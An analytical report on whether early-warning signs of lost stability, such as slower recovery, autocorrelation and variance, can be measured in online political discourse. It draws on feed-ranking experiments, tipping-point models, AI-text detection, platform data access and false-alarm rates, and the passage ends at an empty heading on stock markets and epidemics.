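The effect grows as (c/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) and levels off at c/k. Once the feed returns to normal, the effect shrinks by the factor exp(−kt). The table assumes a push (c) of one degree a week on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party. Recovery time (1/k) is how long an effect takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size when the feed returned to normal.

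| Recovery time | Effect after 1 week | Effect after 26 weeks | Share left 4 weeks after the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.88 degrees | 4.0 degrees | 37% |
| 8 weeks | 0.94 degrees | 7.7 degrees | 61% |

In the fold model, recovery time doubles when the system has covered three quarters of the distance to its tipping point. A one-week trial would barely detect this slowdown, because the effect after a week depends almost entirely on how hard the feed pushes. A six-month trial would show nearly twice the effect, but it would also show this if the feed pushed twice as hard and society's resilience hadn't changed. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to keep measuring after the push ends.

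### Chronological feeds in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, which replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December.

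Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement on issues or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Related experiments that removed reshared posts or cut like-minded content by about a third did not detect a change in polarisation either.

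The project's leaders, quoted in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), said they did not know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggested that three months may have been too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for years. The last possibility matters most for recovery, because feeds could have polarised people years earlier with lasting effect. Removing the algorithm would then leave attitudes unchanged, just as it would if the algorithm had never affected them.

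Meta also altered the ordinary feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in that period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered only the algorithmic figure, and did so throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. This figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

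### A week with fewer hostile posts

A more targeted change did affect people's feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

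The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports two experiments in which the extension changed treated users' feeds for seven days, after three days of ordinary feeds. In one, with 727 people, treated users saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than the control group and ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, with 529 people, they saw 23 per cent more hostile posts and ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

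These figures come from a survey a day after the experiment. Participants also answered questions inside the feed during the week, and in those answers the effect of reducing hostile posts was 3.24 degrees. The drop from 3.24 to 2.11 might be the first day of recovery, but each figure has a margin of error of about two degrees, so the difference could easily be chance. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the effects lasted.

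A much longer trial had an effect of similar size. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The combined polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

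Changing feeds for several months did not have a far larger effect than changing them for one week, as it should have done if feelings recovered slowly. Recovery within a week or two would explain this, but so would a weaker intervention in the longer experiment. The two experiments ranked posts differently, and Stray and colleagues could not change feeds on phones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a browser. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effects had levelled off, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a platform change. That estimate comes from industry experience with how people use platforms, and political feelings may adjust at a different speed.

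### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence of an asymmetry comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so each group included some people who switched feeds and some who didn't.

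| Usual feed | Feed in the experiment | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Held an anti-Zelensky view | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which was not significant. Affective polarisation did not change in either case.

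Gauthier and colleagues trace much of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Their feeds would then have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, even in chronological order. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them.

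The figures also give a rough lower limit of 28 weeks for recovery time, assuming that the algorithm had earlier shifted its long-time users by the same 0.12 and that this shift fades at a constant rate once the algorithm is off. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.03 in seven weeks, so at least 78 per cent of the shift would have remained.

But an effect with a single recovery rate builds up as slowly as it fades. With a recovery time of 28 weeks, newly exposed users would have moved only 22 per cent of the way to their eventual level after seven weeks. In the table, they appear to have already caught up with the long-time users. A list of followed accounts could produce this fast build-up and slow fade, because it grows quickly while the algorithm is recommending new accounts and barely shrinks afterwards.

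The experiment's weak point is that nobody switched the algorithm on and then off. Nature Asia summarises the study as showing that the effects last after the algorithm is gone, but this is inferred from two different groups. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A follow-up could settle the question by switching the algorithm on for chronological users, switching it off again for a random half, and surveying both halves for a year.

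### Persistence is not yet hysteresis

Even a clean result from that follow-up would not establish hysteresis, where restoring the old conditions is not enough to restore the old state. A slow recovery would look the same at first. With the feed back at its original setting, users may gradually unfollow the activists and their attitudes may drift back, but seven weeks is too short to find out.

Lasting changes in individuals also do not imply that society has a tipping point. If each user changes permanently after seeing a certain number of activist posts, and that number varies widely from person to person, then as exposure rises, a few more people change each week and society shifts gradually, without a threshold. Society can also show hysteresis without lasting changes in individuals. In the simplified election model described earlier, voters had no memory, and the hysteresis came entirely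 from people copying each other.

### A model in which polarisation becomes permanent

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulate how contact between people could produce such a threshold. Their model is a legislature with two parties of 50 members, who hold positions on ten issues. At the start, the parties do not differ on any issue. At each step, one member meets another and moves either closer to that person's positions or further away, depending on the distance D between them:

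D = β·(party distance) + (1 − β)·(issue distance)

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 across parties, and issue distance runs from 0 to 1. The weight β is the strength of party identity. The probability of moving closer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(10·(D − (1 − α))))

where α is intolerance of disagreement. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.7. At the start, a typical pair has an issue distance of about 0.18, so two members of the same party nearly always move closer. Members of opposing parties move apart in about 63 per cent of encounters, and each such move makes the next more likely.

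If party identity had played no part from the start (β = 0), members of opposing parties would have moved closer in more than 99 per cent of encounters. But if β falls to 0 after the parties have already drifted to an issue distance of 0.9, their members move closer in only 12 per cent of encounters, and then by at most a tenth of the gap. Disagreement over issues alone now keeps the parties apart. In Macy and colleagues' simulations, polarisation at this level of intolerance never reversed, even when β fell to 0. With α at 0.1 it did reverse, but only after β had dropped far below the value at which polarisation rose sharply.

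They also tested whether a common threat could reunite the parties, by adding an eleventh issue on which everyone agreed. A strong enough threat nearly always reunited them, and a weak one almost never did. With a threat of intermediate strength, the result depended partly on how polarised the legislature already was and partly on chance, so that of two runs with identical settings, one could end in unity and the other in complete division.

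Nobody knows where the threshold would lie in a real society, or whether one exists. Macy and colleagues say that they have not calibrated their model to data and that it may not apply to voters, the media or affective polarisation, the outcome most of the feed experiments measured. They leave open whether changes to Facebook's feed could reverse polarisation. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, also find two stable regimes and hysteresis in a model of social identity. The agreement between the two models makes the idea of a threshold more plausible, but nobody has measured one in a real society.

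### When individuals recover faster than society

The feed experiments changed what individuals saw, while their friends and the people who write the posts carried on as before. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more, because less polarised users share less polarising content and because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking.

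As early-warning indicators, experiments on individuals can point the wrong way, which is worse than missing an effect. In the previous section's example, a chatbot repeats the group's average opinion. If nobody uses the chatbot, 80 per cent of a disturbance remains after one period, whether it affects one person or everyone. If people give the chatbot a weight of 0.9, only 8 per cent of a disturbance to one person remains, compared with 98 per cent of a disturbance shared by the whole group. As people gave the chatbot more weight, experiments on individuals would therefore show faster recovery while the group became slower to correct a shared error.

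Researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, such as towns or large online groups, and compare those communities with similar ones whose feeds were not changed. The result's precision would depend mainly on the number of communities, because people who influence each other do not count as independent cases.

### Tracking recovery time over the years

A monitoring programme could repeat the same small disturbance every year. It might hide most hostile political posts for one week, survey people on the last day, then restore the ordinary feed and survey them again one, two, four and eight weeks later. If recovery took longer from year to year, that would be direct evidence of slowing down. Near a stable state, small disturbances in either direction fade at about the same rate, so researchers could run the test by making feeds slightly better, without making them worse.

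The programme would need far more people than independent researchers have recruited so far. Piccardi and colleagues' estimate from 727 people has a standard error of about one degree. Suppose the disturbance always has an initial effect of 2.1 degrees. Four weeks after it ends, 0.8 degrees would remain if recovery time is four weeks, and 1.3 degrees if it is eight. Each year's experiment would need about 45,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between two years. That is almost five times as many people as Stray and colleagues had. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that researchers know the initial effect exactly and can treat people as independent. Asking each person more often may not help much. In the week-long experiment, each participant answered about a dozen in-feed questions about the other party, but the resulting estimate was no more precise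 than the one from the final survey.

Researchers could apply the disturbance without a platform's permission, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but they would need a dated record of the platform's own changes. If the platform began to recommend calmer posts during the follow-up weeks, the control group would change too, and the gap between the groups could close for reasons unrelated to recovery. Bagchi and colleagues note that the timing and exact effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency changes are still not public.

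The programme would also need an outcome closer to shared knowledge than feelings about a political party, and the experiment would have to change that outcome before researchers could measure how long it takes to recover. Neither the political knowledge measured in 2020 nor the news knowledge measured by Stray and colleagues changed significantly, even among people whose feeds contained extra news from reliable sources.

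A longer recovery time is a bad sign only if the current state is worth keeping. If a society is already stuck in a polarised state like the one in Macy and colleagues' model, people return to that state after a week of calmer posts. A slower return would then suggest that polarisation was becoming less stable.

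## Which indicators can be computed from platform data

Repeated feed experiments would take years to produce a trend, so an analyst who wants an earlier warning has to use existing records. The table lists seven indicators that analysts could calculate from such records. "Computed" means researchers have calculated the indicator from real data, whether or not it gave a warning.

| Indicator | Data source | Sampling interval | Length of record | Main distortion | Status |
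|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation of topics or sentiment | Hashtags, blogs, tweets | Hour or day | 7 months to 5½ years in the main tests | News and scheduled events | Computed |
| Time until a false claim is corrected | X's Community Notes files, fact-checkers' archives | Day | Since 2021 for Community Notes | Claims still uncorrected drop out of the average | Proposed |
| Attention decay | Wikipedia page views, Google searches | Hour or day | Since 2015 for page views, 2004 for searches | Size and type of news story, bots | Proposed |
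| Network correlation | Opinions of linked accounts | One snapshot at a time | Short, because old follower lists are rarely archived | Platforms change who sees whom | Computed in simulations |
| Diversity of ideas | Chatbot logs such as WildChat | Day | 1 year | Changes in who uses the chatbot and for what | Computed |
| Share of AI-generated text | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | About 6 weeks | January 2019 to August 2026 | Detector errors | Computed |
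| Trust in news or science | Opinion polls | Often a year | Decades | Few readings, changes in wording | Proposed |

Most tests for slowing recovery in real online data belong in the first row of the table. Researchers have tracked the levels of diversity and AI-generated text, but not how quickly they recover. The share of AI text is also a driver of decline, so a rise in it is not evidence that public discourse has become less stable.

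Attention decay is the speed at which interest in a subject falls after a peak in the news. It is easy to compute because every big story has a known date from which to measure the fall. But people may stop searching for a claim because they have checked and rejected it, or because they now believe it, and the search counts would look the same in both cases.

Surveys ask people directly what they trust. But Global Tipping Points (2023) points out that surveys, interviews and focus groups are expensive, so researchers tend to run them irregularly and too seldom to identify a transition.

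The time until somebody corrects a false claim comes closest to measuring recovery itself. X publishes files on Community Notes, the notes that its users write on misleading posts, including when each note appeared. Averaging the times of the corrections made so far can hide a slowdown, because it leaves out corrections that have not happened yet. Suppose people correct false claims at a constant rate, after ten days on average. An analyst who checks a batch of claims ten days after they appeared finds 63 per cent corrected, in an average of 4.2 days. If the true average doubles to 20 days, the same check gives 4.6 days, only a tenth longer. The share still uncorrected is a better guide, since it rises from 37 to 61 per cent. Neither figure includes false claims that nobody noticed.

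### Why slow change is hard to detect

Suppose a monthly measure of public discourse has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 in one five-year window and 0.9 in the next. The time a disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size has then risen from 4.5 months to 9.5 months. In the fold model, a system that had slowed this much would have covered more than three quarters of the distance to its tipping point.

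With 60 monthly values in each window, the error formula given earlier gives a standard error of √((1 − 0.8²)/60), or 0.077, for the first window and 0.056 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.077² + 0.056²), or 0.096, so the rise of 0.1 is about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30 per cent of the time. Each window would have to cover 36 years to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent level.

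Variance is no easier to use. It should roughly double, but when autocorrelation is 0.9, consecutive months are so similar that 60 months of data give an estimate of the variance about as precise as six independent values would.

Daily platform data makes a rise in autocorrelation only slightly easier to detect if disturbances take months to fade. Over the same ten years, daily sampling gives about 30 times as many values as monthly sampling, but each value is almost the same as the one before. The daily autocorrelation rises from 0.9927 to 0.9965, a change of 1.1 standard errors, compared with 1.0 for monthly data. The number of times the system has been disturbed and recovered limits what an analyst can detect, and five years leave room for only six recoveries of 9.5 months each.

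Frequent sampling can also measure the wrong process. Suppose slow changes in opinion account for a tenth of the daily variance in a series of tweets, and the news cycle accounts for the rest. If news stories start to last longer, so that the autocorrelation of the news component rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the autocorrelation of the whole series rises from 0.46 to 0.55. With five years of daily data in each window, that rise would be easy to detect, at about three standard errors, even though opinion recovers as fast as before. The vaccine tweets may be an example, since autocorrelation rose in some of the daily counts but not in the weekly ones.

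Sampling more often helps when the process being measured is fast. Global Tipping Points describes research on food crises in which soil-moisture readings taken every 3.5 days gave better warnings than less frequent ones. Soil can dry out within weeks, so the more frequent readings tracked the drying as it happened.

For slow processes, data from many communities would be more useful than hourly data. Eight forums, each with two five-year windows of monthly data, would give about the same 80 per cent chance of detecting slower recovery as one forum with two 36-year windows. This assumes that recovery slows equally in all eight and that their fluctuations are independent. Forums that discuss the same news do not fluctuate independently, so an analyst would need more of them.

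### The dispute over Google Books

A long record is useful only if it keeps measuring the same thing. Google has counted how often words and phrases occur each year in millions of scanned books, and researchers have used the counts to study how societies think. In *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) analysed the 5,000 most common words in English and Spanish from 1850 to 2019. Words related to science and quantification, such as "data" and "result", became more common until about 1980, while words related to belief and the senses declined. Both trends then reversed, and the reversal sped up around 2007.

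In the commentary *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, DeDeo (2022) notes that the ratio of rationality words to intuition words peaked at three to one in 1980 and fell to about one to one over the next forty years. If the counts reflect how people reason, collective reasoning had been declining for decades before chatbots existed.

*Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had already drawn criticism. It counted phrases that mark cognitive distortions, which are inaccurate and overly negative patterns of thinking linked to depression. Examples are "everyone thinks" and "I am a", which often begins a harsh judgement of oneself. In American books these phrases became rarer until 1978 and then surged, passing their levels in the Great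 Depression and both world wars. In German books they peaked around the two wars, which suggests that their use responds to real hardship.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, replied that fiction had become a larger part of the collection since 2000, and that novels contain more phrases about personal experience. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) explains that the mix of books could have changed because Google scanned older books in libraries but received newer ones through agreements with publishers. Those publishers also sell reprints of very old books, which may be why "thou" and "thee" became more common around 2016. Benzon (2021), in a blog post that shares its title with the Bollen study, quotes Schmidt's complaint that Google's 2020 version of the data came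 with almost no documentation.

In their *Reply to Schmidt et al.* (2021), Bollen and colleagues accept that the distortion phrases are about 43 per cent more common in fiction than in English books overall. They calculate that the growth of fiction would raise the count by only 16 per cent between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. Scheffer and colleagues estimate that fiction grew from about 5 per cent of the English collection to about 35 per cent. Those shares imply an increase of between 14 and 25 per cent, depending on the year to which the 43 per cent applies, so the 16 per cent figure is plausible.

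Bollen and colleagues also point to 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases, which did not surge in the same way. This is weak evidence against Schmidt's explanation, because random phrases are not especially common in fiction and more novels would not be expected to raise them. A fair comparison would use phrases that are as common in novels as the distortion phrases are. In a much better test, Bollen and colleagues removed everything that Google labels as fiction and found almost the same surge. Changes within non-fiction could still explain it, such as more memoirs and self-help books and fewer technical manuals. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as DeDeo notes, Google has never published the detailed composition of the collection.

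Scheffer and colleagues faced the same objection and ran several checks. They found similar trends in fiction and in the remaining books, although the surge in intuition words was smaller without fiction. The balance of words in the *New York Times* also rose and fell. In their *Reply to Sun* (2022), they defend their main method, principal component analysis, by arguing that it summarises the largest changes without searching for any particular pattern. This answers the charge that they chose convenient words, but the method would detect a change in the mix of books as readily as a change in how people write.

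DeDeo repeated the newspaper comparison with three more titles and found stronger support for the rise in rational language than for its fall. In the *Guardian*, rational language peaked in the 1950s, about 30 years earlier than in the *New York Times*. In two local American newspapers it peaked around the 1980s, but the decline was weaker. None of the four showed an acceleration after 2000 that social media might explain. Even in the *New York Times*, the shift was about 50 per cent, compared with the threefold change in books. DeDeo adds that Google counts each book once, however few people read it, so a new academic field can change the word counts without changing what most people read.

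A change in what a publisher or platform supplies can also trigger the early-warning indicators. Suppose such a change makes a series of independent values jump by two standard deviations halfway through a window. The variance doubles and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0 to about 0.5. Removing a straight-line trend shrinks these effects, but the variance is still 25 per cent too high and the autocorrelation is still about 0.2.

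### Text that people did not write

Since 2022, AI has changed the mix of online text much faster than publishers changed the mix in Google Books. The data in wordfreq, a free database of word frequencies in many languages, end in 2021. Its maintainer, rspeer, explained in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that AI-generated text had polluted the web pages it relied on. The notice gives the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. rspeer concludes: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans."

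The problem has grown since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* finds that about 24 per cent of web pages had AI text by August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. Government and university sites had about 6 per cent, compared with almost 30 per cent for .com sites. An analyst could therefore reduce the contamination by choosing sources carefully, but official websites are a poor source for studying how the public argues.

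AI text can push the indicators in either direction even when people post exactly as before. Suppose the tone of people's posts varies from week to week, while AI posts keep a constant tone and make up 24 per cent of the total. The average tone then swings only 76 per cent as much as it would without AI posts, so its variance falls by 42 per cent and discourse appears more stable. If the AI posts instead copy the tone of people's posts from the week before, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the average tone rises from 0 to 0.29, even if people's tone in one week is unrelated to their tone in the next.

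### Can detectors remove it?

Filtering out AI text would solve this if detectors were accurate enough, and the best commercial ones do very well in tests. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' claims, including 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and a false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent for GPTZero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts and found no errors. However, a detector with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of classifying 200 texts without a mistake.

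Text written before ChatGPT is a better check on false positives, because almost nobody was using AI to write then. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none as AI-written from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In the study of web pages, Pangram's commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

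Commercial detectors charge by the word, however, so the researchers used free ones, which were much less accurate, for their full sample of 5.1 million pages. They set Pangram's open model to flag 1 per cent of human text in test data as AI-written, but on pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English and 28.5 per cent of those that combined English with another language. In benchmark tests, it missed about 28 per cent of AI text in English and 64 per cent in other languages.

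Two good detectors can agree on how much text is AI-generated but disagree on which texts to remove. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 108 articles in the first group and 10 in the second. At these rates, if Pangram flagged 9 per cent of a newspaper's articles, GPTZero would also flag about 9 per cent, but Pangram would have labelled about a fifth of those articles human.

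A constant error rate is manageable when tracking a trend, because researchers can estimate the rate and correct for it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* does this for false positives, using old pages to estimate them. Correcting for missed AI text is harder because it requires known examples from the models people use now, and much of the available test data comes from 2023 models. Suppose a detector's false-positive rate stays at 4.5 per cent, but the share of AI text it catches falls from 72.5 to 50 per cent as people switch to newer models. If the true share of AI text rises from 24 to 36 per cent over the same period, the share flagged stays at about 21 per cent.

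Social media posts are also harder to classify because detectors do worst on short texts. The web study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and many tweets and comments are shorter than that.

Even an accurate filter would change whose writing remains. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones. Those figures imply that about 57 per cent of all applicants were international, a share that would fall to about 40 per cent if an analyst dropped everyone with a flagged essay. A series of "human" text filtered this way could drift for years just because some groups adopt AI faster than others. The filter would also discard the views of people who used AI only to polish their English.

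### Who can get the data

Several of the sources behind earlier studies have closed or become expensive. X ended free access for academics in 2023. In the same year, Reddit began charging for large-scale access and restricted Pushshift, an archive of posts that many researchers had used. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library for approved researchers. Each of these changes can end a data series or force researchers to continue it from a different source, which risks a jump like the one in the earlier example.

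Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two other ways to get platform data, which the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán describes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Researchers can apply directly to a very large platform or search engine for data that are already public, such as posts. Those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced detailed rules for requests for internal data on 2 July 2025, and the rules took effect on 29 October. According to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), these requests can cover how recommendation systems work. That might include dated records of changes to the feed, which researchers lacked for most of Meta's emergency measures in 2020.

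The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Article 34 of the Act lists these risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse, and requires the same companies to assess them at least once a year. A study of whether false claims on a platform take longer to correct each year should therefore fall within the law's purpose. The Act does not prescribe an indicator, so companies can assess these risks without measuring how long corrections take.

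Platform data are still hard to get despite the right to access them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. The clearest case is X, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included blocking researchers from public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is also contesting the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join its side.

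Chatbot logs are even harder to obtain. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, the duty to share data applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. It therefore does not cover chatbots in general. For most conversations, researchers depend on what companies choose to release or on users who agree to share their chats, as they did for WildChat. Even ChatGPT's complete logs would not yet fill one of the five-year windows in the calculation above, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

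## How often the indicators give false alarms

Nobody could say how often an early-warning indicator would give a false alarm about society-wide discourse, even with complete platform data. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases with no coming shift in which the indicator gives a warning anyway, so calculating it requires many cases without a shift. No one has a list of societies whose shared knowledge collapsed, or a matching list of societies where it held up. Existing error rates come from simulations and from data on psychiatric patients, stock markets and epidemics.

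### Growth that looks like lost stability

Some false alarms are predictable. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) simulated 12 simple curves, six rising and six falling, such as straight lines, exponentials and the S-shaped logistic curve. None of these systems has a tipping point, so any warning is false. Each curve was simulated with two kinds of random noise, one of constant size and one proportional to the curve's value. Of the 24 combinations in the paper's tables (22 according to its text), 11 showed the standard warning, a rise in both standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation.

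The cause is the trend left in the data, as in the earlier example of accelerating growth. One of the 11 was logistic growth with constant noise, and AI adoption may follow such a curve. On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. In Stack Overflow's developer surveys, this ratio for AI tools slightly more than doubled each year, from 0.8 in 2023 to 1.6 in 2024 and 3.8 in 2025. These figures fit a logistic curve, though three points are too few to establish that adoption follows one.

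Suppose people who use AI write longer posts. Average post length would then follow adoption, and its variance and autocorrelation would rise as adoption sped up, even if the community corrected errors as well as ever. Jäger and Füllsack's logistic series stops at 60 per cent, just after its steepest point. If it continued, the slope would flatten, and variance and autocorrelation would fall again. An analyst might mistake the adoption of a new tool for a community coming close to a tipping point and then recovering.

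Detrending removed all the false warnings with each of the three methods the researchers used, while rescaling the data removed none. In real data on global surface temperature, they found that both indicators rose before detrending and neither rose after it. These are easy cases, though, because the curves are smooth and the noise is independent from one step to the next. If the noise grows with the level of the series, detrending does not remove the rise in variance, so an analyst who tracks only variance will still get a false alarm. Jäger and Füllsack also ask whether detrending could remove genuine warnings, but they did not test this.

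### Collapses chosen in hindsight

Researchers often test indicators on historical collapses, and choosing these cases can make the indicators look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the mistake to one made in a California trial. The prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and that the defendant was therefore almost certainly guilty. But in a population of millions, several innocent people may match, so the chance that a matching defendant is innocent can be much higher than 1 in 12 million. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

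Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no population was losing stability, but 266 still collapsed by chance. The researchers cut off each record just before the collapse and measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation. Many of the 266 had much stronger upward trends than populations from the same model that had not collapsed.

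A stable population is strongly pulled back towards its usual size, so it can reach the threshold only through a rapid run of losses. During such a run, each reading resembles the one before and lies further from the average, which raises both indicators at the end of the record. These warnings shouldn't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. Boettiger and Hastings point out that when the warning appeared, each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. An analyst can't simply delete the final run, because that requires knowing the population's stable size, which would itself be moving if a real tipping point were approaching.

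They had more success fitting a model of an approaching fold to each record. None of the 266 fits showed significant movement towards a threshold, though they warn that the bias can affect this method too. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias entirely, because researchers count every case, whether or not it collapses.

The same bias would affect a study of 50 online forums that lost their contributors. If autocorrelation had risen before most of the closures, the researchers would still need to check whether it had also risen in forums of similar size and age that survived. They would have to choose the surviving forums before looking at the indicators.

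### Errors counted in patients

Studies of depression come closer to the right design, because researchers enrol patients before anyone knows who will relapse. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months. The first 28 days set each person's normal range, and a sustained rise above it triggered a warning.

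Restlessness rose in 15 of the 22 people who relapsed (68 per cent) and in five of the 19 who stayed well (26 per cent). In ten of the 15, it rose at least a month before the relapse. Because only 19 people stayed well, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent.

How many people get a false alarm depends as much on the length of monitoring as on the method. Smit and Snippe chose a threshold that would give a stable person one false alarm every 318 days on average. About 25 per cent of stable people should therefore get a false alarm in the three months after the baseline, and almost exactly that share did. Over a year, the same threshold would give false alarms to about 68 per cent of them.

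But restlessness is an early symptom, and the researchers tracked its level rather than how quickly it returned to normal. Tests of slowing down have done worse. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025) looked for rising autocorrelation and variance in the moods of 37 people coming off antidepressants. These signals came before relapse in only 32.9 per cent of participants. Variance rose more often in people who relapsed than in those who stayed well, but autocorrelation did not.

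*Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals in Individuals Receiving Treatment* reports on whether the indicators predicted sudden improvement in 41 people starting therapy. Autocorrelation rose in at least one measure of mood for 89 per cent of people who had such a shift, but also for 62.5 per cent of those who did not. For a typical single measure, the figures were about 44 and 27 per cent. Most of the gap between the 62.5 and 27 per cent false-alarm rates comes from checking several measures. If four independent measures each have a 27 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm 72 per cent of the time. Variance did not help to predict shifts, as it rose in about 11 per cent of people with a shift and 12 per cent of people without one.

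An analyst could instead require two indicators to agree before issuing a warning, but this can also discard most of the true warnings. In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, signals from autocorrelation and standard deviation overlapped by only 28 per cent for shifts into mania and 7 per cent for shifts into depression.

### Stock markets and epidemics

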